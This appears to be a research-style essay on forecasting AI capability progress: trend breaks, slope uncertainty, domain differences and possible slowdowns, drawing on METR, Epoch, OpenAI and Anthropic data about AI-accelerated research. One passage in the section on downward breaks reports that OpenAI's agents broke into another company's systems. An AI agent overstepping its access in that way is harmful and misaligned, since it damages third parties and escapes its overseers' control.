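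nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, offers an explanation that doesn't involve automated research. OpenAI's progress sped up once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up once, in late 2025. The industry-wide rate did not double a second time, so Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

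The public scores give this some support. A line through Anthropic's successive records in Epoch AI's table rises by 13 points a year up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 19 a year from there to Claude Fable 5. The second rate is about 1.4 times the first, or 1.7 times if we join only the first and last points of each period. The table omits Mythos Preview and the unreleased models, so it may understate the change. Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which fits this explanation.

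Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that something other than coding agents must have caused the ECI's 2024 acceleration, because it began at least 18 months before the agents were good enough to help researchers much. Popst suggests that developers are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base, which would make the faster progress temporary. But METR's comparison covers a later period, when the agents were much better, so the timing of the 2024 acceleration doesn't rule out that AI has contributed since then.

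If nostalgebraist is right, the base rate of breaks depends on whose models the prior covers. The industry-wide record broke from trend once, but a prior for Anthropic's next model would also have been wrong in late 2025. The industry-wide rate can also rise without any company speeding up, if the company already improving fastest takes the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic's 10x. As Anthropic's share increased, combined growth rose from 3.2x in 2024 to an annualised 8x in 2026.

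#### OpenAI's research agents

OpenAI's figures are less informative about breaks because they give only a starting and a finishing value. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds over seven months. Either gain could have come from a steady climb or from one large jump when a new model arrived.

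Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the gain may not come from better agents. The agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. If researchers shifted a tenth of their requests from writing serving code to monitoring training runs, the overall success rate would rise by more than 5 points with no change in the agents.

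So far, large increases in the use of AI have coincided with a small increase in the rate of progress. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, up from 0.5. Yet the company's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the effect may not have appeared yet, because the research that agents did in October will show up in later models.

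New methods caused the largest past breaks, so the tail may depend more on where new ideas come from than on how much work agents do. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. If agents commonly contribute to ideas in this way, the past rate of breaks will underestimate the future rate, but a few interviews aren't enough to estimate by how much.

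### Is the slope the real uncertainty?

A third view is that forecasters go wrong mainly by assuming too precise a rate of progress, so they should widen the range of possible slopes instead of adding a heavy tail. METR's findings fit this view well. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate plausible, and thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate either.

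We can compare the two remedies by giving them the same total spread a year ahead, a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Both priors below are centred on the trend and have ordinary scatter of 1.4 points. The first adds random breaks, with the same rate and spread as in the earlier calculation for the ECI. The second has no breaks, but treats the slope as normally distributed around 14 points a year with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the slope's 90% range is about 8 to 20.

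| Result above trend by more than | One month, jumps | One month, uncertain slope | Twelve months, jumps | Twelve months, uncertain slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.7% | 1.8% | 12% | 22% |
| 6 points | 0.5% | 0.001% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| 10 points | 0.1% | practically zero | 1.9% | 0.5% |

At one month, a result 6 points above trend has a chance of about one in 190 under the prior with jumps and one in 70,000 under the prior with an uncertain slope, because even a badly wrong slope causes little error in a month. At twelve months, the two priors give a 6-point miss almost the same chance. The prior with an uncertain slope makes moderate misses more likely and very large ones less likely than the prior with jumps does.

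Which remedy matters more therefore depends on how far ahead the evaluator is forecasting. Someone about to test a finished model needs to allow for jumps, but someone planning safeguards for the next year's models also needs a realistic range of slopes. Using both remedies gives a 0.5% chance of exceeding the trend by 6 points at one month and an 11% chance at twelve months.

Uncertainty about the slope can't explain o1-mini's initial jump in September 2024. That jump amounts to 29 points a year, about twice the average rate since then, and would have surprised even a forecaster who had allowed for a much faster rate.

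Even with a wider range of slopes, the slope needs a heavy tail of its own. If industry-wide progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the old trend would be 14 points too low after twelve months. The prior in the table puts the chance of a rate that high at only one in 15,000, which is hard to defend after METR's report. If the evaluator instead gives doubling a 10% chance, the probability of a result more than 6 points above trend rises from 6% to 16% at twelve months, but is still only about one in 25,000 at one month.

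Some thresholds also concern the rate of progress directly, and for these the prior on the slope is what matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the later assessment and said that Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

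### Should the tail differ by domain?

The documented acceleration is mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR's result is limited in the same way, because Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to verify. An evaluator with a threshold for work that is harder to check, such as giving advice or running a long project, has good reason to expect slower progress and lower the centre of the prior, but slower expected progress doesn't imply a lighter tail.

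One reason is that a short record without breaks is weak evidence that breaks are rare. If a domain has two years of scores and no break, the calculation used for the ECI gives a mean of 0.25 breaks a year, but the 95% interval extends to about 1.3. Many domains have even less data, as WeirdML did for the period before reasoning models.

The next new method might also have its largest effect where progress has been slowest. If developers found a reliable way to train models on work that computers can't check, mathematics would gain relatively little, and the largest surprises would come in domains where progress is now slow. Nobody can estimate the chance of this from past scores, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that slow progress will stay slow.

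OpenAI's task data also suggest that the division between checkable and uncheckable work is too simple. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Writing code to serve models had one of the lowest rates, even though a computer can test code. These figures measure success rather than improvement, so they don't show where the next break is likely. But they show that a good score on programming benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance on a particular kind of programming work.

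A prior for one domain should usually have a heavier tail than a prior for the general index, because an index averages out jumps that affect only some skills. If mathematics made up a third of an index, a 9-point jump in mathematics alone would raise the total by 3. Claude Opus 5, for example, jumped on ARC-AGI-3 without setting an ECI record. In mathematics and programming, an evaluator should therefore keep at least the tail weight of the general record. In other domains, the general base rate is a sensible starting point until longer records are available.

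Even where the data are best, capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this for the capabilities most relevant to AI research. As tests become less precise, the evaluator's conclusion depends more on the prior.

### What could produce a downward break?

Developers could fall below the trend by choosing to slow down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement-learning work while it improved its security after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. In September, Reuters reported that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

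Short delays of this kind have little effect on the index. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause leaves it about half a point below trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, while the typical gap between overall records is seven weeks. Epoch's 90% interval for September extended 3.3 points below the trend, so progress would have to stop for about three months before the next record fell outside it.

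Shelving a release lowers the published record but doesn't make the developer's best model any less capable. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. An evaluator who tests models inside a company should therefore lower the prior only if training has slowed. Someone forecasting public scores should also allow for release delays. The next public release may look like an upward jump because it includes progress from the shelved model.

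A coordinated slowdown would have a larger and more lasting effect than a pause by one company, which may barely change the industry-wide trend because competitors can still set records. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slower pace in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. These were statements of intent, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was still accelerating in October.

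Progress could also slow for technical reasons. Help Net Security mentions a shortage of compute as one possible limit, and research tasks that are hard to automate, and so take up a growing share of researchers' time, as another. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The boost that Popst describes would also fade once developers had scaled up the new methods.

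Most of these causes would reduce the slope gradually rather than lower the level at once, so the lower tail should depend strongly on the horizon. If the rate went back to 6 points a year, the record would be 0.7 points below the current trend after one month and 8 points below after twelve.
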